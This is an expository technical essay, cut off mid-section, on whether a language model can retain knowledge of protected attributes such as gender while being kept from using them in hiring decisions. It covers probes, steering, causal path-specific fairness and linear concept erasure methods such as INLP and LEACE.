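# Can a model keep knowing a concept while being prevented from acting on it?

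## What it means for a model to know an attribute and to act on it

Employers now use large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word in very large amounts of text, to sort job applications. Suppose such a model is given the CV of a software engineer called Maria Keller and answers yes when asked whether to interview her. When it is then asked for a short summary of the applicant, it refers to her as "she". The model can therefore tell her gender, or guess it from her first name and a line about a women's rowing club. This doesn't show whether gender affected its decision to interview her. It might or might not have given the same answer for a Martin Keller with the same career.

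Gender is a protected attribute here, a property of a person that a decision should not depend on. The model "knows" a person's gender if that information can be read from its internal state and used for other tasks, such as choosing a pronoun. This does not imply that the model believes or is aware of anything. Whether the model can keep this knowledge while its interview decisions stop depending on it is partly a technical question that requires some vocabulary.

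### Activations, directions and probes

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, has 24 layers and vectors of 2,880 numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

*new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output*

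Attention carries information from one token to another, for example from the first name to the position where the answer will appear. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next word. In the interview case, the relevant words are "Yes" and "No".

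Each layer adds to the running total rather than overwriting it, so what an early layer writes tends to remain there whether or not any later layer reads it. A model can therefore carry a lot of information that doesn't affect its output.

If one averages the activations for many texts about women and subtracts the average for texts about men, the resulting vector often separates new texts by gender too, although no single number in an activation usually stands for gender. The vector defines a direction, and an activation's position along it serves as a score for the concept. Researchers treat concepts as directions partly because this works fairly often, partly because directions are easy to measure and change, and partly because the parts of a layer read the running total through linear projections. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu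 and colleagues (2026) regard the idea as a useful approximation, not a law. They list representations that do not fit it and warn that a direction affecting a behaviour may not be the only place where the model holds the concept.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations. The researcher runs labelled CVs through the model, records the activations at some layer, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is high when the activation *h* comes from a woman's CV and low when it comes from a man's. The researcher then tests the probe on CVs that weren't used to fit it. This probe is linear, but a small neural network can also be trained as a probe to detect more complicated arrangements. However, a strong enough probe may compute the attribute itself instead of reading it from the activations, or it may fit noise. One check is to train the same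 kind of probe on random labels and see how far the accuracy on real labels exceeds that baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review by Yonatan Belinkov, points out that the researcher must also choose the property in advance. For example, a probe for gender will not reveal that a model has picked up an applicant's age.

### Encoded and used

An attribute is *encoded* if a stated class of probes can read it from the activations. It is *used* if changing it, with all else held fixed, changes the decision on ordinary inputs. Deciding what to hold fixed is difficult because gender can affect a decision through several causal paths, and a norm may forbid some and permit others. For now, two CVs that differ only in a name and a pronoun are a good enough example.

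The words "ordinary inputs" matter because changing an attribute inside the model can also move the decision, and people easily mistake this for use. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rate loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Changing the stated gender in the application moved the ratings by less than 1%. They then removed gender markers from the text and steered the model by changing its activations along a gender direction while it ran. The ratings shifted by about 5%, with men rated the worse risks. This shows that the decision can respond to gender. It may also point to a dependence that the crude one-word swap missed, but establishing that takes further evidence from inputs a bank might really receive.

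Encoding and use give four combinations, and examples of all four exist, though not equally clean ones.

A model can both encode an attribute and act on it. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) trained linear probes on the activations of four open models, using 2,500 artificial conversations in which users stated their gender, race and class. In the three larger models, the probes scored above 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also worked when the user gave only a name. GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names, and powerlifting and martial arts more than twice as often to users with male-sounding names. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found that instruction-following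 models choosing between job candidates picked women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. The candidates' profiles stated these attributes explicitly, so there is little doubt that the models could read them.

A network can encode a property without using it, and the cleanest evidence for this comes from toy problems. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained a small network on artificial data containing a randomly distributed property that had no bearing on the task, and a probe could still read that property from the network well above chance. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues illustrate how this can happen using points on a plane, each with a colour and a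 shape. Telling the colours apart takes both coordinates, and telling the shapes apart takes the same two coordinates in a different combination. A network that learns colour therefore holds everything needed for shape, even though shape plays no part in its answers. Glocker, Jones and colleagues were concerned with disease detectors whose features can be used to predict a patient's race, and they argue that this alone is not sufficient evidence that race affects the diagnosis.

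The evidence is thinner for real hiring decisions. Among the thirteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed gender gaps of 0.03 and 0.11 percentage points, which are effectively zero. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also reports no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender. Such models can presumably tell the applicants' gender. But the gap is an average, so decisions that favour men and decisions that favour women can cancel out. In the thirteen-model comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, with 1,750 pairs in which only the man got a yes and 827 in which only the woman did. Some of those differences may be noise, but if they are caused by gender, a model with equal numbers in each direction would show no gap despite using gender in its decisions.

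A failed attempt at steering is also weak evidence that a model does not use a piece of information. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) could read a distinction from behavioural economics, between a gain or loss still on paper and one already settled, from the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Pushing the activations along the corresponding direction did not reliably change how much the model chose to gamble; the median change was zero at every strength. So that direction does not reliably control that choice, but the model may still use the distinction by some other route. Barez and colleagues make the same point about experiments in which removing information does not change behaviour.

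**Neither encoded nor used.** If nothing in a CV bears on gender, a model has no gender information to encode or act on. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) came close to this condition with anonymised CVs that listed no hobbies, activities or languages. The language models tested recovered gender with a score of 0.472, roughly what guessing achieves when the two groups are of equal size. The study tested what the models could infer and did not probe their activations, so this is indirect evidence about encoding. The condition is fragile, because the models could infer gender well once the CVs included leisure and extracurricular activities. Such details act as proxies, which are features that carry information about a protected attribute. Even careful wording may not remove them all. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and found that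 gender was still recoverable after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording. Accuracy was 67% in the weakest case reported, and the words that indicated gender included ordinary ones such as *Sport*.

A model can use an attribute that a weak probe barely detects. The best demonstration comes from an image model rather than a language model. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained the model to count black shapes on a grid. They then replaced the activation for the shape in a one-shape image with the activation for the same shape in a two-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, even though linear probes could read the count from those activations only poorly. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but the same replacement had no effect.

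*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in an 80-layer language model. Probes read a conversation partner's level of expertise most accurately at layer 8 (79%, against 25% for chance), but transplanting the difference between two dialogues at that layer had almost no later effect (0.01 on a scale where 1 means the change carries through completely). From layer 40, the effect exceeded 0.90, while probe accuracy had fallen to near chance. These results are only suggestive, because the corpus held 28 artificial dialogues and the transplanted difference includes anything besides expertise that distinguishes the two dialogues.

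The paradox disappears because whether an attribute counts as "encoded" depends on the class of probes used to look for it. A model computes its output only from its activations, so an attribute that affects the output must leave some trace in them. The trace may be spread over many tokens, or take a form that no linear probe can detect. Glocker and colleagues hold that an attribute must be readable to be used, which is nearly right for the layer they examined, the last before the output. The output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so an attribute that shifts the output on average can also be detected by a linear probe. This isn't guaranteed at earlier layers, because several layers of computation still follow. An auditor who finds no trace of gender with a linear probe at layer 20 has therefore not shown that gender doesn't affect the decision.

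### Why keep the knowledge, and why delete it

The simplest reason to keep a model's knowledge of an attribute is that a general-purpose model needs it. A model that cannot represent gender will get pronouns wrong. It will also fail to recognise discrimination in a text. If a rejection letter tells a woman that clients prefer to deal with men, a model reviewing the letter has to recognise both that she is a woman and that she was rejected for it. In medicine, sex can affect the right diagnosis. Cyberey and colleagues removed medical questions of that kind from their gender test because different answers for men and women would not indicate bias. Wang and colleagues note that American disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation and not merely identical treatment. A model that cannot use the fact that an applicant is in a wheelchair cannot suggest an interview room without stairs.

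Supporters of deleting the knowledge argue that a model cannot act on what it does not have. If the deletion is complete, nobody needs to anticipate every prompt and every CV where the attribute might matter. It is reasonable to worry about missing some of these cases, because a model can pass an explicit test and still fail an implicit one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5 declined over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", yet its career suggestions followed the gender associated with the sports a user liked. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found information about age, race and sex in disease detectors for several kinds of medical image, and linked this encoding to unequal performance across groups.

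That link is not by itself evidence that the model uses the attribute. Glocker and colleagues re-examined such gaps in chest X-ray models and found that some shrank or vanished once they balanced the test patients for race, age and disease prevalence. Those gaps came at least partly from who was in the test set.

The disagreement is mostly about whether we can verify that a model does not use gender in its decisions. If we could, deleting the concept would add little, at least for fairness, and would stop the model from using it for other tasks. Without that verification, deletion may be worthwhile for a narrow tool, such as a program that only decides whether to interview a candidate and never has to choose a pronoun. A general assistant that screens CVs and also drafts letters would lose much more.

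### Three places to intervene

The easiest way for the employer to intervene is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to disregard race and gender. This requires no access to the model's internals and leaves its knowledge intact, but it works only if the model complies. In the hiring experiment in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), such instructions worked in simple tests but failed when the prompt included realistic details about the employer.

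One can instead change the activations during a run, for example by setting the component along a gender direction to the same neutral value for every applicant. This requires access to the model's internals. While the edit is on, the model may also have trouble with pronouns. Turning it off restores the full concept, because the edit doesn't change the weights, the numbers set in training that stay the same from one run to the next. Whether the model has kept the knowledge therefore depends partly on whether the question is about its weights or its behavior during the edit. An operator could apply the edit to interview decisions and leave it off for everything else.

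The remaining option is to change the weights through further training, so that the altered behaviour holds in every run. Wang and colleagues showed that training can greatly change how much decisions depend on an attribute, although in their study the change was in the unwanted direction. They compared ten models with their own earlier versions, from before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This later training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, and it worsened the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. It also made the models far more responsive to qualifications.

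Training can reduce a model's use of an attribute without reducing its knowledge of it only if the two are separable inside the model. There is some evidence for this from a different attribute, the model's confidence in its own answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let Gemma 3 27B decline to answer quiz questions. Steering its internal confidence from low to high cut the rate of declining from 66.5% to 7.0%. They estimated that about 67% of this effect came from a change in the confidence signal and 26% from a change in the rule that turns a given level of confidence into a choice. The split depends on a statistical model, and the result may not carry over from confidence to gender. But the analysis treats the signal and the rule as separately measurable, and a hiring model that kept its knowledge of gender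 without acting on it would need a changed rule and an unchanged signal.

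## Which causal routes from an attribute to a decision are forbidden

In the autumn of 1973, the graduate school of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men who applied and 34.6% of the 4,321 women. To investigate whether this was sex discrimination, the statistician Peter Bickel and his colleagues compared the admission rates of men and women within each of the 101 departments and found no significant difference. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. As Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues recount in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025), Bickel's group attributed the gap to wider social biases and found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committee.

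Sex could affect admission at Berkeley through the choice of department, because departments differ in the share of applicants they admit. It could also affect how a committee treated an application. Most later writers on fairness consider the first route acceptable and the second unacceptable. That judgment depends on the details of the case. The first route would look much worse if the university had kept certain departments small because they attracted women.

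The same problem arises with CVs. Maria and Martin Keller have identical careers, so comparing them shows only how the name and pronoun affect the decision, not whether gender affected it through the career itself, for instance by influencing which college an applicant attended.

### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph represents each route as a chain of arrows from causes to effects. Every variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and some noise, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. For Berkeley, the equations are:

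*department = f(sex, noise)*

*admission = g(sex, department, noise)*

An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. This can give a very different answer from comparing groups in the data. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) illustrates this with an invented employer who hires 6% of men with a criminal conviction and 20% of men without one, compared with 1% and 5% of women. Nearly all the men in the data have a conviction and hardly any of the women do, so the raw hiring rates are about the same for people with convictions (5.95%) and without (5.15%). But if a coin toss decided who had a conviction, the employer would hire 3.5% of those with one and 12.5% of those without. The employer penalises convictions heavily, but this doesn't show in the raw rates because most people with convictions are men, whom the employer prefers.

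A counterfactual question is about a particular person, for example what the decision on this applicant would have been if she had been a man. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, answer such questions in three steps. They infer the applicant's noise terms from the known facts about her, set the attribute to its other value, and recompute everything that depends on the attribute while keeping her noise terms fixed.

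Their fairness criterion follows directly. Write *Ŷ(a)* for the decision after an intervention that sets the protected attribute *A* to *a*, and let *X* be the applicant's other features. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if, for all values,

*P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)*

Both sides describe the same actual applicant, with features *x* and attribute *a*. Her chance of each decision must be the same as it would have been if her attribute had been different and everything downstream of it had changed accordingly.

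A decision-maker that never sees the attribute can still violate this criterion. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. Members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer will overcharge them even if it looks only at the colour of the car. A decision rule that uses only things the attribute does not affect is certain to meet the criterion, but in hiring there may be few of those.

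Counterfactual fairness forbids every causal route from the attribute to the decision. Under this definition, Berkeley's admissions would count as unfair even if the committees had treated all applications alike, because a woman might have applied to a department that was easier to get into had she been a man.

### Forbidding some routes and permitting others

Nabi and Shpitser cite an American appeals court that framed employment discrimination more narrowly in 1996. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and "everything else had been the same". This question combines two worlds. The employer sees a man, but his qualifications are the ones the applicant acquired as a woman. The corresponding formula is a nested counterfactual:

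*Y(a, M(a′))*

It denotes the outcome *Y* if the attribute were *a*, while the mediator *M* had the value it would have taken if the attribute were *a′*. A mediator is a variable on a route between the attribute and the decision. At Berkeley, *Y(male, M(female))* is the decision on an application that the committee believes to be a man's, sent to the department that the applicant would have chosen as a woman. Two differences then separate the routes:

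*direct effect = average of Y(a, M(a′)) − average of Y(a′)*

*indirect effect = average of Y(a) − average of Y(a, M(a′))*

Adding the direct and indirect effects cancels the nested term and leaves the total effect of the attribute. The same idea extends to graphs with many mediators. A path-specific effect is the change in the decision when variables respond to the attribute's new value along the chosen routes and to its old value along all the others.

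Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of the attribute on the decision along forbidden causal paths. To remove it, they look for the probability distribution closest to the real one in which that effect falls within a chosen tolerance, ideally zero. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) call a decision fair to an individual if it matches the one that person would have received had the attribute been different along the unfair paths only.

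This mathematics doesn't determine which paths are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a fitness test on which men and women might score differently. The test may be a reasonable requirement for construction workers but not for accountants. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) also treats the choice as specific to the domain. The direct route is sometimes allowed. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) mention an admissions committee that considers race directly, as affirmative action, but wants to block any influence of race through culturally biased tests.

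An auditor may find it easier to list permitted variables than permitted paths. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) uses such lists to control what a language model writes about invented job applicants. If education is on the list for salary, sex is allowed to affect salary through education, including when education affects salary through employment, but not through employment alone. Lawyers call such an exception business necessity.

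### A score with three routes

Suppose a program scores job applicants. The attribute *A* is 0 or 1, *C* measures the prestige of the applicant's college, and *E* measures relevant experience:

*C = A + noise*

*E = 0.5A + noise*

*score = 0.4A + 0.6C + 1.0E*

The noise terms average zero. Changing *A* from 0 to 1 adds 0.4 to the score directly. It also raises *C* by 1, which adds 0.6, and raises *E* by 0.5, which adds 0.5. The total effect is 1.5.

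Now suppose the norm permits only the route through experience. The employer may reward experience even though the groups differ in it, but neither the attribute itself nor college prestige may give one group an advantage. The forbidden effect is the difference between *Y(1, C(1), E(0))* and *Y(0, C(0), E(0))*. Experience keeps its value for *A* = 0 in both terms, so the effect is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0.

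The calculation for a single applicant goes the same way. An applicant with *A* = 1, *C* = 2 and *E* = 1.5 must have both noise terms equal to 1, and her score is 3.1. If *A* had been 0, she would have had *C* = 1 and *E* = 1, for a score of 1.6. If *A* had been 0 along the forbidden routes only, her experience would have stayed at 1.5 and her score would have been 2.1. The forbidden routes therefore add 1.0 to her score, and the permitted one adds 0.5.

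Dropping the term 0.4*A* while keeping the other weights fixed leaves an effect of 1.1, of which 0.6 is still forbidden because it runs through college. A program retrained without *A* could also shift weight onto the remaining features. Removing every trace of *A* from all the inputs brings the effect to zero, but it also eliminates the permitted 0.5.

Chiappa and Gillam's method is more selective. It corrects each variable for the part of it that came through a forbidden route. In this example, that means subtracting 1.0 from the score of everyone with *A* = 1:

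*corrected score = 0.6(C − A) + 1.0E*

College still counts, but only relative to what is usual for the applicant's group. The applicant above gets credit for attending a more prestigious college than *A* alone would predict. Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a constraint against proxy discrimination that would also remove the forbidden effect here, but it would do so by ignoring college altogether, which would discard that information about her.

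| Change to the score | Total effect of *A* | Forbidden part | Permitted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Drop the direct term | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Remove every trace of *A* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the forbidden effect | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The corrected formula contains *A*, so a program that lacked information about an applicant's group could not determine when to subtract. Here, the program needs the attribute to avoid acting on it in the forbidden way.

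### When data can reveal these effects

Nobody has such equations for real applicants, so an auditor must estimate the effects. Ordinary data are enough in the simplest graph, which has one mediator and no hidden common causes. For Berkeley, the auditor calculates the difference between men's and women's admission rates in each department, then averages these differences, weighting each department by how many applicants of the baseline sex chose it. An average of zero can be misleading because, as Bhadane and colleagues point out, one department may favour men and another women.

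Hidden common causes are a more serious problem. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that some unrecorded factor might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Suppose men applied to hard departments only when they were exceptionally well prepared, while women applied regardless of preparation. Equal admission rates within a department would then suggest that the committee was favouring women, since it admitted equal shares of a stronger and a weaker group. If the pattern were reversed, equal rates would conceal discrimination against women. Bhadane and colleagues note that most papers using Berkeley as an example ignore this possibility, and they develop statistical tests that allow for it.

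A path-specific effect can also be impossible to estimate when one variable lies on both a permitted and a forbidden path. Suppose that college also affects experience, and that the norm permits every route through experience but forbids college from affecting the score in any other way. Isolating the forbidden effect would require the same applicant's college to have one value when it influences her experience and another when it influences her score. No experiment on people can arrange this, because she attended one college. Okanović and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that, for each variable on the permitted list, any direct cause that the attribute affects is also on the list. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary, since stronger assumptions can sometimes make the effect possible to estimate without it.

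Researchers disagree about what to do when the data do not determine the effect. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) searches all the causal models that fit both the graph and the data, and reports the largest and smallest effects among them. In areas such as predicting reoffending, Nabi and Shpitser would rather admit failure and wait for a better method than apply a makeshift correction that preserves the discrimination.

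Claims about individuals require an even stronger assumption. The calculation for the applicant with *C* = 2 assumed that her noise term would have been the same with *A* = 0, but it might have been different. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, shows that no experiment can distinguish these two possibilities, although they can lead to different verdicts on the same decision rule.

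Silva gives the same answer to Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), who argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal criterion adds little to requiring equal rates across groups. A rule can produce equal rates and still treat individuals differently from their counterfactual selves. Silva shows that equal rates imply counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, which the data alone cannot establish.

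All of these methods start from a graph, which may be wrong. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), no method for inferring a graph, whether classical or based on asking a language model, reliably recovered the path that a conclusion about fairness depended on.

Counterfactuals are harder to estimate for text, because a CV has far more features than a table of admissions. Tian, He and colleagues (2024) report in *SPARC* that earlier work had tested path-specific methods only on tabular data. They avoid estimating the counterfactuals by training for a simpler condition, that the features carry no further information about the attribute once the true outcome is known. They prove that this is enough to remove the direct effect in their graph, and test the method on data that include chest X-rays. The condition permits every causal route through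 the true outcome. That may be reasonable for a diagnosis, but in hiring the recorded outcome is often an earlier employer's decision, which may have been biased.

One advantage of auditing a language model is that the auditor can test the last step, from CV to decision, by giving the model any CV and seeing what it does. How the attribute shapes CVs remains uncertain. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) deals with this by building an artificial population of 60,884 CVs in five occupations from American survey data. It treats education and experience as permitted mediators and name and address as forbidden ones, and has small or older models score each CV from 0 to 100.

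Yu and colleagues examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute. In 6, direct and indirect effects pointed in opposite directions and roughly cancelled, so checking only the total effect would have missed them. In 53, both qualifications and demographic proxies had a significant effect. Of the 80 combinations without a profile photo, 49 showed a direct effect, although the résumés did not state the attribute.

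That last result is puzzling, because a model can learn an unstated attribute only from something else in the résumé. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the attribute and used it. But they merged rare categories of some variables to make estimation stable. If they merged first names this way, part of the "direct" effect may come from differences between names in the same category. The finding is good evidence that attributes influence the scores, but weaker evidence about how they do so.

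### The objection that causal fairness can backfire

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that even when a university knows the causal graph, the equations and its own norm, enforcing that norm can harm the people it is supposed to protect. In their example, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both an applicant's preparation and her test score. The university sees only race and the score, and wants to block the route from race through opportunities to the score. It has a limited number of places, and its decision-makers want to admit students who will graduate. They also value diversity, to varying degrees.

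In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy that satisfied this constraint was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission, regardless of score. Other policies would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the simulation. For almost every distribution of applicants, if a policy satisfies path-specific fairness, there is another policy, limited to the same number of places, that every decision-maker considered would prefer. The theorem assumes that the decision-makers agree on who is worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree only about how much weight to give to group membership. The theorem also requires technical conditions, chiefly that the value of applicants varies continuously.

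The lottery result requires more. For the applicant with the highest chance of admission, the constraint sets her chance equal to the average chance of the people she might have been with a different race. None of them has a higher chance than she does, so all of them must have the same chance as she does. If she might have had any test score, then everyone in the other group has that chance, and a similar step shows that everyone else does too.

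The argument fails if race shifts every score by a fixed amount, as *A* does with college in the linear example. In that example, the applicant with *C* = 2 would have had exactly *C* = 1, and the corrected score still ranks people. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such shifts unlikely in reality. The lottery result also applies only to versions of path-specific fairness that require equality for every exact combination of features, which excludes Nabi and Shpitser's. Policies that satisfy the other versions are still typically worse than some alternative.

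Silva was responding to other critics, but his defence of counterfactual fairness is also relevant to this objection. He says that the criterion limits what information a prediction may use but doesn't rule out other goals. A university could predict graduation with a counterfactually fair model and then reserve some places for students from a particular background. This is a sensible way to use the criterion, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which is about final decisions. Once the university reserves places by group, its decisions violate a constraint that forbids group membership from influencing them.

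The theorem is also limited in practice, because its best policies set a separate threshold for each group, which the law may not let an employer do. The employer may then have to choose between a constrained policy and one that uses the attribute in a way nobody intended. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) offers some help with that choice. It proves that the total loss from removing several causal effects can be split into a sum of losses, one for each path, so an employer could see how much loss each prohibition causes.

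Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, prefer changing the goal to constraining the policy. In their example, an employer wants to maximise the quality of an employee's work multiplied by the hours worked. Parental leave reduces hours, so the employer benefits from guessing who will take it. If the goal instead compares a person's hours with the average for people who take the same leave, the employer no longer benefits from guessing.

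Their example also shows a gap in the causal definitions. Future parental leave does not cause anything in the application, so changing it in the causal graph changes no decision. A policy that guesses from age and gender who will take leave, and rejects those people, therefore counts as fair with respect to leave. This matters for language models because they are good at such guesses, and a causal graph of the applicant's life includes the leave but not the model's guess about it.

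### Carrying the routes inside a network

Finding that guess requires a graph of the model's own computation. Okanović and colleagues use a causal model whose variables are facts about a population. They distinguish it from earlier work that places the causal model inside a language model, with activations as the variables and the layers' computations as the equations.

Researchers know this inner graph much better than any graph of society. With the input and weights fixed, each activation follows from earlier ones, so no hidden common causes remain. Researchers can also set any activation to any value and run the rest of the model, which lets them compute the nested counterfactual instead of inferring it. They run the model on Martin Keller's CV, record the activation at some component, and insert it at the same place while running the model on Maria's. The output is *Y(Maria, M(Martin))*.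 They can even pass Martin's value to one later component and Maria's to another, which they could not do with an applicant's college.

Rules about which routes are forbidden are hard to apply inside a model because nobody has labelled its variables. People can argue about whether college prestige should count because they know what a college is. An activation is a list of numbers, and nobody can apply a norm about colleges to those numbers without first working out what they represent. Probes help only partly, because later layers may not use the information a probe detects.

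A model may also combine forbidden and permitted effects in one internal quantity. Suppose it combines college and experience into *h = 0.6C + 1.0E*, then computes the score as 0.4*A + h*. The effect of *A* through *h* is 1.1, of which 0.6 is forbidden and 0.5 permitted. Setting *h* to the value it would have had with *A* = 0 removes both parts. Removing only the forbidden part requires intervening earlier, where college and experience are still distinct, or knowing enough about *h* to subtract exactly 0.6. Internal components can also interact, so the effects of blocking them one at a time may not add up to the effect of blocking them together.

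The case is more hopeful when an internal variable has several uses. A model that reads CVs may form an internal estimate of gender from indirect evidence, such as a name, a pronoun and a rowing club. That estimate can affect both the interview decision and the choice between "he" and "she" in a summary. If separate later components handle these two tasks, one could block the estimate's effect on the decision without changing its effect on the pronoun in the summary. One would then have to check whether the name or the club still affected the decision by a route that bypassed the estimate.

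An intervention on a screening model succeeds if it meets three requirements. The forbidden effect has to be zero, or within a stated tolerance, on ordinary inputs and not just on average. The permitted effects should be as large as they were before. A stated class of probes should still be able to read the attribute from the activations about as well as without the intervention. Dropping the direct term from the linear score fails the first requirement, because an effect of 0.6 still reaches the score through college. Removing every trace of *A* meets the first requirement but fails the other two. The corrected score can meet all three if the program keeps *A* available for the subtraction.

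## What concept erasure deletes, and what it leaves readable

Concept erasure changes a model's activations so that a stated class of probes can no longer read a concept from them. If it removes all information about gender, the employer doesn't need to know which internal routes carry gender to the interview decision. The method gives up on keeping the attribute readable in the hope of eliminating the forbidden effect. Whether this works depends on the class of probes. The best-known methods guard only against linear probes, but the layers after the edit can compute nonlinear functions of whatever remains.

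### Deleting one direction at a time

An activation with only two numbers is enough to show how linear erasure works. Let *g* be +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and let *e* be the applicant's experience, measured from the average, with variance 1 and no relation to gender:

*h = (g + e, e)*

The first number minus the second is exactly *g*, so a linear probe with weights (1, −1) reads gender perfectly.

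Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, trains such a probe and then subtracts from every activation its component along the probe's weights *w*:

*h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w*

Once the probe's direction is removed from the activations, the probe gives every input the same score. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, explain that the method then trains a new probe on the edited activations, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats until no linear probe can predict the concept.

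In the example, the first round turns the activation into (*e + g/2*, *e + g/2*). The old probe reads zero, but gender is still there, and it has spread to the second number, which didn't contain it before. A second probe finds it along the direction (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves (0, 0), which erases experience as well as gender.

The waste occurs because the best direction for a probe to read is generally not the direction in which the groups' averages differ. Here men and women differ on average only in the first number, but the probe reads both. The same mismatch causes waste in real activations, but they have thousands of dimensions, so losing a few directions matters less. The mismatch also matters for steering.

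### Zero covariance

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, starts from a condition instead of a loop. Nora Belrose and colleagues published it in 2023. The condition is that the edited activations have zero covariance with the concept *z*:

*Cov(h′, z) = 0*

Zero covariance between a model's activations and a concept is equivalent to linear guardedness, which means that no linear probe predicts the concept better than a constant guess. If the concept has two values, zero covariance means that both groups have the same average activation.

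If the groups have the same average activation, a linear probe gives them the same average score. The usual training losses are convex, so replacing each score with its group's average never increases the expected loss. Since both groups have the same average, this replacement amounts to a constant guess, and the probe can't achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This result is about the training loss, not the share of correct guesses.

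Many edits meet the condition, including multiplying every activation by zero. LEACE chooses the one that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance. For activations centred on zero, the solution is:

*h′ = W⁺ U Uᵀ W h*

The formula works from right to left. The matrix *W*, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix, whitens the activations, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. Next, the orthogonal projection *U Uᵀ* removes the direction in which the whitened activations covary with the concept. Finally, *W⁺*, the inverse of *W* (or the nearest thing to an inverse when some directions have no variance), undoes the whitening. If the activations are not centred, one subtracts their mean first and adds it back at the end.

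For a concept with two values, the three steps reduce to one subtraction. Write *c* for the covariance between activation and concept and *Σ* for the covariance matrix of the activations:

*h′ = h − c · (cᵀ Σ⁻¹ h) / (cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c)*

The numerator *cᵀ Σ⁻¹ h* is, up to scale, the output of the best linear predictor of the concept. LEACE thus estimates gender as well as a linear method can, then subtracts the average difference between the groups in proportion to that estimate. In the example, the predictor's output is *g*, the direction *c* is (1, 0), and the result is (*e*, *e*), which preserves the information about experience.

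This map needs gender labels only for fitting. The corrected score in the linear example needed every applicant's group, whereas LEACE estimates the group from the activation. Even the labels for fitting may be hard to get. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a related projection using users' profile descriptions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They removed the directions in which activations covaried with the profile text, and this often worked as well as or better than removal based on explicit labels.

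LEACE removes average differences between the groups, whatever their cause. If the men in the data had more experience than the women, *c* would point partly along experience, and the edit would remove that difference too, even where a norm permits the employer to act on experience.

### Preserving the task label

Holstege and colleagues try to limit this damage with a method called SPLICE. It keeps LEACE's condition and adds another, for a task label *y* that the activations should continue to predict:

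*Cov(h′, y) = Cov(h, y)*

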